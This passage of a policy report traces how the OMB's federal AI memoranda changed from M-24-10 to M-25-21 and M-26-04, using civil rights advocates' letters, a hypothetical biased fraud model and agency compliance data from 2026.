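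It is hard to say how much the coalition influenced this, because M-24-10 already required agencies to test what they bought. OMB would therefore have needed contract terms on access even if no civil rights group had asked.

### The letter of March 2025

By March 2025, OMB had a new director, Russell Vought, and Trump had ordered it to revise both memoranda. On 6 March, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025), the Leadership Conference and 11 other groups wrote to Vought. They asked him to keep M-24-10's minimum practices and its transparency rules, including the AI use case inventories.

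They argued that AI was already changing public services and American life, so people needed to know when the government was using it to make decisions about them, and agencies needed to weigh its risks against its benefits. The signatories added that harmful AI wastes public money. This point restates the coalition's August 2023 argument that a biased system is a broken one, in terms more likely to appeal to a budget director. It is a good reason to test AI systems, but it doesn't show that every practice in M-24-10 was worth the burden on agencies.

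The Leadership Conference's second argument was that federal law "mandated" these provisions. Congress did require the inventories, in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The argument is only partly right about the minimum practices, because the AI in Government Act called for advice on bias, not compulsory steps. In 2024 OMB relied on both statutes, and on its older powers over information technology, to defend its authority to make agencies stop using a system. Those laws may well have allowed Young to impose that duty without requiring Vought to keep it.

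Third, the signatories argued that Trump's own first administration had laid the foundations of M-24-10. In December 2020 he had ordered agencies to compile the first inventories and to look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". If anything, this was a stricter standard than Young's, which asked whether the benefits "meaningfully" outweighed the risks. The signatories also quoted OMB guidance from 2020 on considering discrimination, but it was a weaker precedent because it covered the regulation of AI outside the government, not agencies' management of their own AI. This history showed that Vought could keep the safeguards without contradicting Trump's earlier policy, though not that Trump had already required the detailed checks Young added.

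The letter's tone was very different from that of Wiley's January statement, in which she accused Trump of abusing his power. The 13 groups wrote about American leadership in AI and taxpayers' money, and quoted the president with approval. The ACLU led the effort, so the coalition may not have chosen the wording, and a request to an official naturally calls for more tact than a press statement.

The change also affected what the groups emphasised. The coalition used the word "equity" throughout its 2023 comments, but the signatories did not use it in their 2025 letter. They asked Vought to keep all the minimum practices and stressed several, including impact assessments, real-world testing, human review and the ability to opt out. They did not stress the comparison of results across demographic groups, which would have revealed the gap in the fraud model. On 3 April, four weeks after the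 letter, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21.

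## What did the replacement rules keep, and what did they drop?

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), which Russell Vought signed on 3 April, kept most of what the 13 groups had asked for in March. Agencies must still test their most consequential AI systems, assess the likely effects, let people appeal, publish an inventory, and stop using any system that doesn't comply. But Vought removed the requirements to check whether a system works worse for one demographic group than for another and to tell people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them.

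The new memorandum is about a third shorter than the old one (roughly 9,700 words versus 14,700, by Friedler and Selbst's count). Its drafters may therefore have cut some of the language only to shorten the document.

### What changed in the text

Vought merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or critical infrastructure. Young had set six additional practices for rights-impacting AI only. Vought's single replacement list has clear equivalents for just two of them, appeals and public input.

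| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing results across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No such instruction; the impact assessment must cover possible effects on civil rights |
| Disparities an agency finds | Reduce any that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity | "Appropriate mitigations" for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
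| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
| Choosing a human alternative | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, apart from a choice about joining some pilots |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides, certifies yearly and reports to OMB; public summary | The same |
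| Ruling that a listed use is not covered | Chief AI Officer decides after a risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days; public summary | An "appropriate" official notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing; OMB can ask to see it; public summary |
| Pilot programmes | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

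Vought rescinded Young's practices only four months after agencies had to start following them, and he gave agencies a year to put his own in place.

Vought also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be covered. He removed election systems and a long entry on education, which had included detecting cheating, influencing admissions and deciding eligibility for student aid. He also removed software that reads emotions, copies a person's likeness or makes recommendations about child custody. These systems can still count as high-impact, since the definition mentions access to education and effects on civil rights, but an agency that doesn't treat one as high-impact no longer has to explain why.

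A smaller change to the wording of the presumption has the same effect. Young's presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Vought's applies only to AI that is already a principal basis for the decision. Both directors used "principal basis" in their definitions, so much the same systems should be covered. But under Young, an agency had to justify in writing why it was exempting a system that only influenced its staff, whereas now it can conclude that the presumption doesn't apply.

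The replacement rules add two requirements that strengthen them. An identifiable official must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact system after seeing any comments from the independent reviewer, and the impact assessment must summarise costs and expected savings. Vought dropped the suggestion that agencies consider the practices when setting their criteria for federal grants, which was all the coalition had won on grants.

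M-25-22, the companion memorandum on purchasing, replaced M-24-18 on the same day. It still requires contracts to ensure that high-impact systems follow the minimum practices. According to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, the memorandum also bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent and urges agencies to buy American AI.

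### The fraud model under the new rules

Take the hypothetical fraud model again, which wrongly flags 8% of honest claims from group A and 14% from group B.

Detecting fraud against government services is still on the presumed list. An official might argue that the presumption doesn't apply because the model only sorts claims and investigators decide who committed fraud. That argument is weak, because the model's flag alone delays the payment. But to make it, she would only have to document her conclusion for the Chief AI Officer, without the system-specific risk assessment that Young had required.

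The agency could also start with a pilot, perhaps on one region's claims for a few months. During the pilot, it would have to apply the minimum practices only "where practicable". Claimants should be able to opt in or out "when possible", but an agency is unlikely to let people opt out of a fraud check.

The two memoranda differ most on testing. Under the replacement, the agency must still test the model before launch, but it can calculate that the model wrongly flags 8.6% of all honest claims without breaking that figure down by group. Its impact assessment must describe any information in the data about legally protected groups and discuss possible effects on civil rights. A conscientious official would take that as a reason to look for a gap between groups, but a less conscientious one could write a paragraph about possible effects without ever calculating the separate rates of 8% and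 14%.

Once someone found the gap, M-24-10 required the agency to reduce it if it made the government's treatment of people less equitable, whether or not it was illegal. In the replacement memo, Vought asks for "appropriate mitigations" and gives unlawful discrimination as the example. Three weeks later Trump signed his order against disparate-impact liability, so an agency lawyer could now advise that the agency doesn't need to fix an unintended gap.

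An honest claimant in group B loses her notice as well. She may still ask for human review, but OMB no longer requires the agency to tell her that there is something to review. The Constitution or the benefit statute may require some notice that her payment is on hold. The end of the opt-out doesn't affect her, because the opt-out never covered systems used only against fraud.

### The disagreement over M-25-21

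The Leadership Conference responded in a blog post, *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, by Wildgen, a member of its communications staff. She granted that the memorandum was "strong in some areas" and that it reaffirmed a commitment to trust, safety and fairness, but objected that it left out "critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency". She did not name a deleted provision. Much of the post was about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which, she wrote, was reportedly already using AI to choose which federal staff and services to cut. That is a reason to doubt whether agencies would obey any such rules, and it would have applied to M-24-10 too.

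The ACLU, which had led the March letter, responded more favorably. It listed the safeguards that had survived, including testing, impact assessments, monitoring, appeals and the duty to discontinue unsafe or unfair systems. It said the guidance would help make federal AI trustworthy and accountable. Its one specific objection was to the loss of express notice of adverse decisions. Brookings went further and concluded that OMB had reinforced the Biden administration's framework.

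Friedler and Selbst also found the continuity more striking than the differences. They attribute it partly to the two statutes that require OMB to issue guidance and partly to staff who had worked on AI policy under earlier administrations. But they identify two real changes. The memorandum moves away from individual rights such as notice and opting out, and it gives lower priority to bias and equity, words that no longer appear in it.

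The text supports Brookings, the ACLU, and Friedler and Selbst on structure. The replacement rules kept the strongest provision in M-24-10, the general duty to stop using a non-compliant system. Wildgen's headline is overstated, since Vought promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" and kept civil rights officials on the larger agencies' AI governance boards. The Brookings commentary omits the main losses, which were testing across demographic groups and notice to individuals. It also presents the publication of waivers as new, although Young had already required it.

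On discrimination, Wildgen was right in substance, and Friedler and Selbst make the case more carefully. They accept that some of the cuts could be tidying but think deliberate weakening is more likely. One small edit supports their view. Young's list of risks included AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect", while OMB's new version refers to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new phrase drops the reference to effects, and it is slightly longer than the old one, so the change was not made to save words.

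The ACLU was the most precise about transparency. People affected by a decision lost their right to be told about it, while outsiders kept access to the inventories and the public summaries of waivers. Wildgen's broader complaint fits the people affected much better than it fits outsiders.

### "Woke AI" and the purchase of chatbots

By July 2025 the coalition was directing its requests to Congress and companies instead. When Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, The Leadership Conference called the order "a license to discriminate for profit". It asked Congress to require regular audits and prohibit discriminatory algorithms, and it urged companies to adopt its Innovation Framework, a voluntary guide to building AI that respects civil rights. The "license" charge doesn't fit the order well, because Trump was setting terms for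 what agencies buy, not for the private decisions on home loans, jobs and health care that the coalition gave as examples.

OMB turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025 with M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models. They must ask each vendor for four things:

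- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary document on the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to terminate the contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

OMB began using the word "bias" again eight months after Vought had removed it, but with a different emphasis. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and OMB's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. OMB does not require anyone to check whether a model serves one racial group worse than another. The memorandum would almost certainly not cover the fraud model, because it isn't a language model.

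Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supports the stated aims but doubts that OMB can achieve them this way. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors will supply their own test results, with no independent evaluation required. She also criticises the fact that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most of the leading developers already had government contracts by then, including xAI, whose Grok model her organisation and others had told OMB was neither objective nor neutral.

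The text supports her on both points, though OMB did tell agencies to amend an old contract before using any option to extend it. Her complaint that reports of bad outputs go only to the vendor is less well supported. OMB also required agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, though members of the public have no equivalent.

### "No federal safeguards to speak of"

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on the day OMB issued M-26-04. Maya Wiley replied for The Leadership Conference that the coalition would not accept a ban on state and local rules when there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". She accused Trump of threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, and called on Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act.

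As a description of the government's own AI, her claim was formally wrong because M-25-21 was in force, and the coalition's blog post had praised parts of it. Her claim was closer to the truth in practice, since agencies still had almost four months to put the minimum practices in place.

But Wiley was talking mainly about companies. She called the order a "free pass" for the technology industry and said that automated systems had wrongly kept people from housing, health care and jobs. No general federal law required landlords or employers to test software for discrimination before using it, and M-25-21 did not apply to them. She was close to right if by "safeguards" she meant rules that make companies check for discrimination in advance, but wrong if she meant that people had no federal protection at all. The civil rights statutes and the Medicare rules on insurers still applied.

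OMB's memoranda don't bind state benefit offices, so if a state's software wrongly denies someone benefits, the only AI-specific rules that apply may be in state law.

### What agencies have done

Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with M-25-21. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found only about 20 plans when it reported on them. A 43-day government shutdown then delayed the yearly inventories from December until late January 2026.

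OMB's combined inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, a 105% increase over the previous year, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a lower figure, apparently because it starts from a higher count for 2024. Some of the growth reflects only better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly by listing research projects it had previously left out.

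Agencies classed 12% of their AI uses as high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the two older categories a year before. The number of uses in these categories still rose, from about 340 to about 430, because the total grew so much. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses.

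Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not, about one for every four they classified as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. She considers that test extremely narrow. Friedler told the site that the test confuses some officials and offers others a loophole, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. Their criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the Biden memorandum that Friedler worked on, which used the same test.

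The deadline for the minimum practices passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what the site learned after contacting 28 agencies:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
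| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses in operation |
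| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The last group includes some of the agencies that matter most for civil rights. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph a person and search for the face in a database. The department classed the app as high-impact but had not shown publicly that it had completed the required practices. It had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

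Agencies have rarely used waivers, the coalition's first concern in 2023. FedScoop found one in use, at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Chief AI Officer had waived the tool's independent review, although the department did not class it as high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Agencies that wanted to avoid the practices have mostly reclassified their systems. Some of those changes are easy to defend. The two systems that Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant.

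The inventories reveal little about how well any of this works. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that descriptions are typically a single sentence and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had given more detail in 2024 about how it was protecting veterans. The department may be taking the same care as before without describing it. But OMB no longer tells agencies to compare error rates between groups, so a complete entry can omit the figure that would show a gap like the fraud model's.
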